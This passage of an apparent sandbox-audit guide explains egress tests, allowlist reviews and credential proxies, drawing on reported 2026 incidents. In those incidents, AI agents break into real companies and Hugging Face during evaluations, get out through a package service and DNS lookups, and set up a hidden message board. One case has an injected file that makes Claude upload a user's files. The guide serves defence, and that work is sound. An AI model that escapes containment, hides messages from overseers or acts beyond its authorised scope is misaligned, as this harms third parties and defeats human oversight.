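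| SSH agent socket | Forwarded | None stated | The sandbox can list the developer's public keys | Turn off forwarding |

The first mount works as the developer configured it, and a test that checked only reading and writing would have passed it. The socket in the last row connects to a program that holds the developer's SSH keys and signs requests with them. Docker forwards the socket by default, so it can be present without anyone requesting it.

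The developer should repair the skills store before recreating the sandbox. Otherwise, the new sandbox will load whatever the old one wrote there, even with read-only access. The developer should also delete the markers by hand, because files in directly mounted folders and in the skills store stay on the host after the sandbox is gone.

### Whether strict mounts make agents less useful

If an agent cannot write to the real project, the developer can't watch the files change or run the new code on the host straight away. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* acknowledges this inconvenience and recommends direct mounts for focused work on a single branch (a separate line of changes), where the developer and the agent take turns.

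In clone mode, the agent can still edit, test and commit code. When it finishes, the developer runs `git fetch` to copy the agent's branch to the host repository, then reads the commits and the diff before merging. The fetch does not alter the developer's working files or transfer Git hooks. Although clone mode is the stricter mount, it is more useful for running several agents at once because they can work on separate branches, which direct mode does not allow, according to Docker's comparison.

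The developer still has to review the agent's branch before merging it, because it can contain an altered build file, which will run on the host like any other. In Docker's guide, the agent can also push its branch straight to the shared repository. CI jobs can start on a push, so they may run the agent's changes before anyone has read them. A team that relies on review should have the developer push instead. Reading one set of changes at the end is probably easier than answering dozens of permission prompts, but a tired reviewer can still skim a long one.

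Office workers rarely have Git. A Cowork user can get some of the same protection by copying the necessary documents into a dedicated folder, connecting reference material as read-only, and checking the finished files before moving them back. This takes some effort and may not suit large collections of files, which Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* warns can be slower to work with.

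The objection is strongest when a developer is watching the agent and wants to see each edit as it happens. A direct mount is reasonable in that case if the developer still reviews the files that host programs run. When the agent works unattended, nobody is watching the edits, and a private clone requires little more than a fetch and a review that the developer should do anyway.

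## Internet access nobody knew was open: Anthropic's evaluations with Irregular

A network path can stay open without anyone having asked for it, and unlike a mount, it may not appear in a list. In July 2026, Anthropic found that some of its cybersecurity tests had run with such a path for months.

Irregular, an Israeli security company, built the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve hidden information. Claude's prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the machines did have internet access, and neither company knew.

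### Three incidents, then a fourth

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, Anthropic began a review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, the earliest from April, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had identified the three incidents by 24 July. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the access.

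In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs.

| Model | Runs | How it came to leave the exercise | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company's domain matched the fictional target's name | Credentials taken, a production database accessed, records deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Instructions inside the exercise named a Python package that did not exist | A malicious package with that name ran on 15 real systems, and the model used one security company's credentials |
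| Internal research model | 1 | It could not reach its fictional target | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It was unable to abort its task | It broke into third-party systems |

In July, Anthropic described the harm in the first row of the table as stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

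All four incidents count as escapes in an escape audit, even though none of the models had to break through a barrier to get out and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape in the first three.

Anthropic has also changed its explanation of why the models carried on, which affects how much an auditor should expect a better prompt to help. In July it said the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when the signs of a real internet became clearer, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the models as reckless and biased in their reasoning, though it still believes the attacks would not have happened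 if the environments had been isolated as intended.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is investigating the incidents under an agreement with Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November 2026 report on AI's part in Anthropic's research is separate from this investigation.

### Irregular's other customers

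Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google have also disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. OpenAI's case closely resembles the first row of the table. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the instructions ruled out internet access, but the environment had it, and the model attacked a real site whose domain matched the fictional target. Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had breached an outside company because of a similar error, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). Bloomberg gives no details of Google's incident.

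Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all these disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database. The instructions gave the model the simulated target's name and internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed inside the simulation. But the invented name matched a little-known real domain that Irregular's background check had missed, and in a handful of runs models targeted that real domain. Irregular now recommends rechecking such names before each run, since someone can register a matching domain long after the test was written.

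A single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the three incidents from July each involved a different fictional scenario and only one depended on a matching name. If Anthropic is right, the open path existed in more than one exercise, and disabling one would not have closed it in the others. Irregular says that it has fixed the problem and that no issues remain open. However, it has published few technical details, and *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the firm declined in August to say whether further customers were affected. A customer that wants to know whether its own tests were affected has to check their connections.

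### The direct egress check

Anthropic's list of measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely includes carefully validating every internet path before the evaluations began. One way to do this is a direct egress check, in which the auditor tries to connect out from inside the environment, using every kind of traffic that might get through, and watches from outside for what arrives.

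The audit starts with a list of every machine that the agent can use or is supposed to capture, and the auditor repeats the check on each one. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent's job is to take over other machines, and it can then connect from each one it captures. A test run only in the agent's starting container could therefore pass even if a target machine had an open connection. Anthropic says that the misconfiguration left the machines Claude accessed during the evaluation with live internet access.

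The auditor also needs their own server to receive the test traffic. A small rented one is enough if it has a domain name, an address in each of the internet's two addressing systems, IPv4 and IPv6, and listeners that record every connection. Using this server keeps test traffic off other people's servers. It also avoids the problem with NVIDIA's GitHub test, where a refusal could have come from the website itself.

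| Attempt from each machine | Safe result | Repair if it gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a new, random name in the auditor's domain | No query arrives at the domain's name server | Use a resolver that answers only for approved names and forwards nothing else |
| Open a web page on the auditor's server, by name and by numerical address, with the proxy settings and without them | Refusal in the firewall or proxy log; nothing arrives | Refuse all outgoing traffic by default, at a firewall outside the sandbox |
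| Connect by SSH, on a mail port and on an arbitrary high port, over both TCP and UDP | Refusal in the firewall log; nothing arrives | Replace broad rules with a list of exact addresses and ports |
| Repeat the attempts above over IPv6 | The same | Apply the same rules to IPv6, or switch it off |
| Connect to a marker server on the organisation's internal network | Refusal in the firewall log; nothing arrives | Block the private address ranges, then list any exceptions |
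| Connect to the cloud metadata address, 169.254.169.254 | No connection | Block the address and remove cloud permissions the machine does not need |

Several of these rows exist because a rule can cover less than its author thinks. Proxy settings are often just environment variables, which programs can ignore, so a web request that obeys them tests only the proxy, not whether a program can bypass it. Linux firewalls may keep separate rules for IPv4 and IPv6, so a team that writes only the IPv4 rules can leave IPv6 open. UDP, which along with TCP is one of the two common ways of carrying traffic between programs, needs no reply. The sender may therefore be unable to tell whether a UDP message arrived, and the test has to check at the receiving end.

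Internal addresses matter because an environment without internet access can still reach the company's file servers or a neighbouring exercise. The private ranges in IPv4 are 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12 and 192.168.0.0/16. Parts of these ranges will often belong to the exercise, so the auditor needs a map of which addresses the agent may use. The marker server should be just outside those addresses.

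On most large clouds, a machine can query the metadata address for information about itself, and the response may include temporary credentials for the cloud account. The auditor does not own this service, so the test should stop as soon as the connection opens, without requesting anything. Some clouds also offer the service at an IPv6 address, which needs the same test.

### Controls and logs

In an environment that should be offline, the positive control for web traffic has to be a connection that is still allowed, not an ordinary web page. The rules for outside evaluators in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) allow only one outside connection, to the model's own API (the service through which programs use the model). Reaching that API shows that the machine's network works.

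The other attempts need controls too. Running the same command from a computer outside the sandbox shows that the auditor's server is up and listening, but not that the command works inside the sandbox, where the program may be missing or broken. A poorly written script will record a missing `ssh` program as a blocked connection. So the auditor also uses the same tool inside the sandbox to connect to a machine in the exercise that the agent is allowed to reach.

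Then the auditor compares the command's output, the firewall log and the server log. Suppose an SSH attempt fails at 14:02. If the firewall log shows a refused connection from that machine at 14:02, the test passes. If neither log shows the attempt, something else stopped it, perhaps a missing route that could later be restored, and the result is inconclusive. If the server log shows a connection, the path is open, even though the login failed and the sandbox shows an error.

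A clean result covers direct connections only. Transitive reachability, through an approved service, needs a different test.

### Why name lookups need their own test

Programs normally send name lookups to a resolver, a server on the local network. If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it queries other servers, and the lookup eventually reaches the server responsible for that domain. The sandbox has then sent data to an outside server without connecting to it. The firewall rule against the sandbox's own traffic didn't apply, because the outgoing traffic came from the resolver.

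A name lookup carries text that the sender chooses, and the reply carries text back. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that should have had no internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The Press Trust of India reported that the gap was in the filtering of name lookups.

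The test uses a new name each time because resolvers cache recent answers. If someone had recently looked up the name, the resolver might answer from its cache without sending a query to the auditor's server, and an open path would look closed. The auditor should also ignore the error message inside the sandbox, since "not found" can come back even after the query has reached the internet. A second lookup, sent directly to a resolver on the internet, shows whether the machine can bypass the local one. For the positive control, the machine looks up a name that the exercise needs.

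### Reading transcripts instead

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The July figures show that a random sample would have been little help.

A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random from the 141,006 runs would have about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six that went wrong. Each affected run has about a 0.71% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of missing all six is about (1 − 0.0071)⁶, or 95.8%. The reviewer would need to read roughly 15,400 transcripts for an even chance of finding at least one, and about 55,000 for a 95% chance.

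That assumes the reviewer can recognise an affected run on sight. These runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Irregular says the trouble often started hundreds of turns in. The models had been assigned to carry out attacks, so the logs were full of legitimate ones. Irregular puts the rate of affected runs at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, which is consistent with Anthropic's six in 141,006 (about one in 23,500).

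A connection test is much more likely to find the fault because the path was open whether or not a model used it. The thousands of uneventful runs in a misconfigured environment had the same fault as the few that did harm. One web request from an affected machine to the auditor's server before the first run could have revealed it. Because the request has to come from an affected machine, the work grows with the number of different environments, not the number of runs.

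Transcripts are still the only way to learn what an agent did with an open path, and a targeted search does far better than a random sample. Anthropic's search found three incidents in about a day. It missed a fourth, from January, because the transcripts selected for the search didn't include it. Anthropic found the missing set only in August, while collecting material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

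Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. A firewall log records the connection regardless of the model's reasoning or statements.

### Who tests when a vendor runs the environment

The public accounts disagree on whose mistake it was. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction attributing it to a misunderstanding between the two companies, which is also Anthropic's version. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said at a Bloomberg event in November that there was "a misunderstanding due to an error"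 and that the isolation controls were not set up as intended for those tests. He also mentioned time pressure. Irregular usually completes at least thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours.

The misunderstanding matters to an auditor because each company could have believed that the other had settled the question of internet access, and both would have taken a prompt that said "no internet access" as confirmation. A written statement of the intended access for each evaluation, signed by both companies, would give auditors something to compare the test results with. Irregular has since promised clearer documentation of each exercise's setup and assumptions.

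The vendor has to run the egress check, because it controls the network and holds the firewall logs. Anthropic takes this view in its new rules, which require evaluators to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation and to probe the sandbox for weaknesses under close human supervision. Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each exercise has a solution, since an agent that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere, as the internal research model did.

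But the customer should test too, because it supplies a model without the usual cyber safeguards and tells that model what the environment is like. A customer that relies on the vendor's assurance, even a signed one, has only the single layer of protection that failed here. A vendor may reasonably object to outsiders probing infrastructure that holds other customers' work. Even then, the customer can use the agent's own tools to attempt a few connections to its own server before the exercise begins, and refuse to continue if any arrive. This takes minutes and needs no access that the agent doesn't already have.

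Contracts can cover what happens after an incident. SC Media's commentary argues that every evaluation should leave a record of its configuration, so that if a vendor discovers a fault months later, the customer can find out which runs were exposed. Lowenstein, a law firm, advises companies to require notice of incidents that begin in a vendor's environment and reach theirs. It also notes that the party that caused the harm held the main evidence but read it only after an unrelated event. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted by Nolan, was also concerned that the tests seemed to have no real-time monitoring.

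The last thing to correct is the prompt. Anthropic now tells evaluators to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open. Based on the September evidence, this wording would probably have helped with Opus 4.7 but may have done little for Mythos 5.

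### When the internet access is deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar-looking incident in the same month, but it had given its models internet access intentionally. AISI's *Incident Report* says it tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran several models on two cyber challenges, for a total of 122 attempts. In 10 of these, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The actions failed, and as far as AISI knows they did no harm.

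This environment would have passed an egress check, because the open connection matched the approved configuration. The configuration did not limit how the agents could use that connection. According to Out-Law's summary of AISI's technical report, the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet.

AISI noticed its incident quickly. Its security team saw unusual data transfers leaving the research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, whereas Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August. Having someone watch the network makes a large difference. The behaviour was also far more common at AISI, occurring in 10 of 122 runs, so a reviewer who read 30 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 95% chance of including an affected one.

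The two cases have added to a debate about whether cyber tests should have internet access. In October 2026, an open letter with 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked organisations to keep tests of models with cyberattack capabilities offline by default. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may understate what a model can do. The Next Web (2026) observes that opening the sandboxes would reverse a generation of practice.

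Irregular's argument is somewhat convincing for tests of what an attacker could do online, but weak for the exercise with the matching name, where the target was at an internal address all along. Anthropic's rules seem a sensible compromise. Evaluations have no internet access by default, and if one needs it, Anthropic works out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. AISI resumed most of its evaluations at the end of September on similar terms. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and redesigned tests.

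Where internet access is deliberate, the auditor tests its limits. The approved configuration should name the destinations and actions that the exercise needs. The auditor sends one request that the configuration allows and another, to a server the auditor controls, that it forbids. The allowed request should go through. The forbidden one should be refused or, if the design relies on monitoring, should stop the run and alert a person. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security agency, also advises testing the emergency shutdown. The auditor can use the forbidden request for this test and time how long the operators take to cut the connection.

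## Approved destinations that lead further: OpenAI's package service

A direct connection test shows what a sandbox can contact by itself, but not what approved services can contact on its behalf. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test environment reached the internet through the internal service that supplied their software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

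### The design before the incident

OpenAI's August technical report describes a design that many companies use in some form. Each model run had its own container, with tools such as a shell, Python and a package installer. The containers were not supposed to contact public package registries. They sent their requests to Artifactory, a JFrog program that downloads packages from the registries, keeps copies and supplies them to the containers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Artifactory had internet access for this limited purpose. Some runs could also fetch web content through a second service, WebCache.

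An arrangement like this reduces outside connections and makes installations more reliable. But many runs shared one copy of Artifactory and one credential for it, so the service connected the runs to one another as well as to the internet.

Most of the trouble in July came from runs of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block such work. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated", with network access limited to installing packages. That seems to have been accurate for direct connections. On 9 July, an agent with administrator rights on the virtual machine containing its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory, OpenAI's package service.

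### The warning signs, in order

The first recorded sign was a file that an agent wrote to Artifactory on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach them through Artifactory, and the attempt left a file there. On 12 May, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a file its task needed. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, turning the package service into a message board. They used the shared credential and didn't exploit any flaw.

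By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep (a search for open services across a network) inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this alert and the observation in May among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The June decision is harder to excuse because the responders already knew that agents were using the package service to reach other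 parts of the network.

Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised user and other evidence that someone had taken administrator control. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July, OpenAI had rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the routes it knew to be vulnerable and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although colleagues had seen it in May and again in June.

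Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public bug-tracking site through the rebuilt service. The repairs had dealt with known flaws, and OpenAI's log shows three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, so the service might well have passed a retest of the old route. But it could evidently still connect to websites unrelated to packages. It also let agents create folders without credentials, and they used the folder names for a new message board.

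Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for answers to their test ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of Artifactory's permissions prompted the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to the break-in. The alert came 54 days after agents first reached the internet through the service.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), published two weeks before the technical report, says the escape took an hour, which makes the warning period look much shorter than it was. The research model behind most of the activity had been in training while the message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, making them more likely to do so later. An open path in a training environment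 can therefore do harm even if nothing valuable leaves through it, so training environments need the same audit as test environments.

Unsolvable tasks also contributed. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents in May had also been stuck, which supports Anthropic's request that evaluators confirm each exercise has a solution.

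### What an audit could have found

An audit in late April could have found the main weaknesses without discovering any software flaw. The simplest was write permission: a run that installs packages only needs to download them, but an auditor who tried to upload a harmless file would probably have succeeded. OpenAI's timeline calls the shared credential a "reader" credential, so an auditor who only read the configuration could easily have assumed that it did not allow writing.

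Opening the same file from a second container would have exposed the shared storage and shown that supposedly separate runs could exchange information. The auditor would have seen the shared credential in the launch configuration. A shared credential gives every run the same permissions and makes it hard to tell from the service's log which run sent a request.

To find the onward access, the auditor would have needed to run the direct connection test on Artifactory's own machine, trying one public registry and one unrelated server. If both connections worked, anyone who took control of Artifactory could use it to reach the wider internet.

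The audit would probably have missed the flaws. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and the agents got past it by combining flaws that nobody had reported before. But an auditor can find out what someone would gain by taking over a service without knowing how they might do it.

On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research run exploited a separate weakness in WebCache. Through it, they used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, then set up a relay there for further requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July break-in. Still, an audit should check whether a service meant for reading web pages also forwards requests that change data on other sites.

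### Checking each entry on the allowlist

The review starts with every destination the sandbox allows, which may be more than the team wrote down. In its instructions for testing its agent sandbox, GitLab lists four destinations that are always allowed, including the machine that hosts the container and the customer's GitLab server. The GitLab server stores code and can start automated jobs, so it deserves a full review even though nobody added it to the team's list.

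For each entry, the auditor then works through six items. The tests below use a package service as the example.

| Item | Check | Safe result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed operations | From the sandbox, download a package, then try to upload a harmless marker file | The download works and the service refuses the upload | Allow only the requests that installation needs |
| Identity | Find out which credential each run uses; repeat the upload without one | Each run has its own read-only credential, and anonymous callers cannot write | Issue separate credentials; turn off anonymous writing |
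| The service's own egress | On the service's machine, connect to a needed registry and to the auditor's server | Only the registry connection works | Limit the service's outgoing traffic at a separate firewall |
| Shared storage | Leave a marker from one run, if the service permits it, and look for it from another | The second run cannot find it | Separate the storage, or make it read-only for all runs |
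| Administrative functions | From the sandbox, request a harmless status page meant for administrators | A gateway refuses the request before it reaches the service | Move these functions to a network the sandbox cannot contact |
| Logs | Look up all the tests above in the service's log | Each request appears with the run that sent it, and the forbidden ones raised an alert | Log refused requests too; add the missing alerts |

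The upload without a credential matters because agents could still leave messages after 6 July, even though OpenAI had removed the shared credential. The service accepted some changes from anonymous callers. Anyone who replaces a credential should check what the service allows without one.

An upload test can also miss shared storage. OpenAI describes agents in training passing messages in the addresses of web pages that appeared on a shared index. A package service may also show one run which packages another has requested, even if neither can upload anything. The auditor can request an obscure package from one run, then check from a second whether the service's listings reveal the request. This leak is minor for ordinary office work but matters in an evaluation that depends on agents working alone.

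An intrusion can also persist through shared storage. On 19 July, agents from a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's storage, and used it to regain administrator access. Other agents had replaced a trusted piece of software in the store with their own version, although OpenAI found no evidence that any run had used it. After a suspected intrusion, the team should therefore rebuild the storage from a clean source as well as repair the software.

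GitLab recommends blocking the administrative routes and limiting the proxy's outgoing connections to the registries it serves. It also recommends checking the logs for unusual activity. A package service normally handles short connections and small downloads that nearly always succeed, so warning signs include connections that stay open, large outgoing transfers, repeated requests for packages that don't exist and any call to an administrative function. An auditor can test the alert for nonexistent packages by requesting a few invented names and seeing whether anyone responds.

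GitLab also advises treating any service that an untrusted workload can reach as if it were exposed to the internet. That means applying security updates promptly and enforcing strict login rules. Internal services often get less attention because only trusted employees are supposed to use them, but that assumption fails when an agent running unknown code can reach them.

### A graph with four nodes

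Transitive reachability is easiest to see in a graph. Each node is a system, and each arrow means that one system can open a connection to another. A simplified version of the package service has four nodes: the sandbox, the package service, a public registry and the rest of the internet. It has three arrows:

- sandbox → package service
- package service → registry
- package service → rest of the internet

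No arrow runs from the sandbox to the internet, so the direct connection test passes. To find everything the sandbox might reach, the auditor starts with the sandbox, adds each system it can contact, then adds every system those can contact, and repeats until nothing new appears. The first step adds the package service, and the second adds the registry and the rest of the internet, which completes the list of four nodes.

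Removing one arrow changes the result, but some choices are much better than others:

| Arrow removed | What the sandbox might still reach | Effect on installing packages |
|---|---|---|
| None | Package service, registry, rest of the internet | Works |
| Package service → rest of the internet | Package service, registry | Works |
| Package service → registry | Package service, rest of the internet | Works only for packages already in storage |
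| Sandbox → package service | Nothing | Fails |

The repair in the second row is the best choice because the agent keeps access to the packages it needs, but exploiting a flaw in the package service no longer gives it direct access to the wider internet. A firewall outside the service has to enforce the change, because whoever controls the service could undo a setting inside it.

The graph deliberately shows the worst case, in which an agent can take over any service it can contact and use all of that service's connections. Most services will never fail so badly, but assuming that they could lets an auditor find a dangerous route before anyone knows of a flaw along it.

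A real graph has many more nodes, and credentials can add arrows. If the package service holds a key to a cloud account, the graph has an arrow from the service to whatever that key can access. *Why human-speed defense has failed*, an SC Media commentary on the incident, suggests starting with the action that would do real damage and working backwards through the boundaries meant to prevent it, then following the route forwards. Working backwards first is more practical in a large network because an auditor can start with a few important systems instead of mapping everything.

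### The right address and the wrong account

The graph treats each destination as a single node, which can hide a problem when many customers share a service. Claude Cowork originally ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Its allowlist included the address of Anthropic's API, because Cowork can't work without it. An outside report to Anthropic showed that this entry alone let files leave the user's control.

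In the reported case, a malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy let the request through because the destination was on the allowlist. The API then accepted a file from someone with a valid key, as it was designed to do. Unlike in OpenAI's case, no service had to fail or connect to anything else.

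Anthropic now suggests thinking of each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. In the graph, the API would become two nodes, one for the user's own account and one for all other accounts. The sandbox needs an arrow only to the user's own account.

Anthropic closed this onward route by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to the API only if they carry the token issued for that machine's session. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere, which would have been another route. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program.

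To test a repair like this, an auditor creates a second account and sends a harmless request from inside the sandbox with that account's key. The sandbox should refuse that request but allow an ordinary one that uses the session's token. The auditor then checks the second account from outside to confirm that nothing arrived. An agent that gained administrator rights in the virtual machine might also be able to interfere with a proxy that runs there, so the audit should consider that case too.

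The same weakness can affect cloud storage, code hosting and most other services where anyone can open an account. An allowlist entry for a storage provider may cover every customer's files. A proxy that reads only the hostname, like Claude Code's default one, can't distinguish between accounts when the account key is in the encrypted part of the request. The usual fixes are to use a proxy that decrypts traffic to that service, use a private address that connects only to the company's account, or remove the entry.

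### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI cut off all outgoing traffic from its research containers and blocked their access to Artifactory, which it later removed from that environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new design is meant to ensure that compromising a single workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. In the four-node graph, this means that no service the sandbox can contact may have an arrow to the internet.

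According to the technical report, high-risk runs are not allowed internet access, either directly or through another service, and can use only cached web content. Network limits apply separately at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster of machines, so a mistake in one doesn't disable the other. OpenAI also added controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits. It did so in response to an incident on 19 July, when agents with stolen cloud credentials created new entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to traffic from the internet.

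These changes did not close every path. After the escape through name lookups on 20 September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced ("frontier") models. The company said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) that training resumed on 1 October and that frontier models no longer have live internet access during training. They use an "offline world" of saved web pages instead. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), outer network limits cut the whole training cluster off from the internet.

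Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI intends to keep the restriction until its safeguards improve enough to justify broader access, but has not said what improvements are needed. The offline world is still an approved destination. An auditor would want to know whether agents can write to it, whether it ever fetches a live page, and whether agents in one run can see traces of another.

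### Can any allowlist be safe?

One objection is that no allowlist can be safe, because any service on it may contain an unknown flaw. Nobody can inspect a package service and certify that it has no flaws left, and OpenAI's experience supports the objection. The company repaired one set of flaws in early July, and agents found another way through the same service almost as soon as testing resumed. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* listed escapes from hardened virtual machines among the discoveries of its testing agents.

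But Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026) argues that whether someone can exploit a flaw depends partly on whether their input can reach it and on the protections around it. Cloudflare has an interest in this argument because it sells such protections, but the events of 9 July support it. An agent that already controlled its virtual machine could not get past OpenAI's network controls directly. It got out through the exception in those controls, a service with broad internet access.

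If that service had been able to contact only a few registries, the agents would have needed a second failure, either in the firewall or at one of the registries. Suppose agents have a 10% chance of defeating the service and a 10% chance of defeating the firewall behind it. If the two are independent, the chance of defeating both is 1%. If the service holds an administrator key for the firewall, defeating the service also defeats the firewall, and the chance rises to about 10%. OpenAI therefore asks for overlapping, independent controls.

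An allowlist can't guarantee containment, but the choice of entries still matters. The other option is to have no entries at all. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that the company's coding agent runs commands without network access by default. This blocks direct uploads, but it also prevents the agent from downloading software that a project needs.

Cutting off internet access gets harder as the operation grows. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. He also questioned whether the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said in September that training draws on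 many different resources and that thousands of researchers keep changing the environments.

OpenAI moved to saved web pages a month later, which suggests that these difficulties were manageable for training, at least for a company that could afford to build the collection. OpenAI has not shown that they are manageable for every evaluation. Engadget reports that the company considers live access unnecessary for "most" evaluations.

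A smaller team can often get much of the benefit with a simpler setup. If an agent works on a project with a known set of packages, the team can download them in advance, put them in read-only storage and run the agent without a package service. Someone will sometimes have to add a missing package, so this suits a stable project better than an experimental one. If the agent needs new packages all day, a live service is reasonable, provided that it can contact only the registries it serves and that agents can't write to it.

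## Credentials the agent can use: the Docker Sandboxes proxy

The destinations an agent may reach and the credentials its requests carry together determine what it can do. OpenAI found this when agents used a shared credential to write to its package service.

Docker Sandboxes uses credential injection to keep API keys out of the virtual machine. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a paid or private service. For about eleven weeks in autumn 2026, a flaw in the product could send those keys to an attacker's server, even though they never entered the virtual machine.

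### How the proxy adds a key

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes the design. For a developer who runs Claude Code in a sandbox, it works like this:

1. On the host, the developer runs `sbx secret set anthropic` and enters the key. Docker saves it in the operating system's password store, such as Keychain on a Mac.
2. In the virtual machine, the agent sends a request to `api.anthropic.com` with a placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`, where the key would normally go.
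3. A proxy on the host intercepts the request and checks whether its destination belongs to a service that the sandbox's configuration declares.
4. If it does, the proxy looks up the key, writes it into the request's authentication header (the line that identifies the caller) and forwards the request.
5. Anthropic's server accepts the key and replies to the agent.

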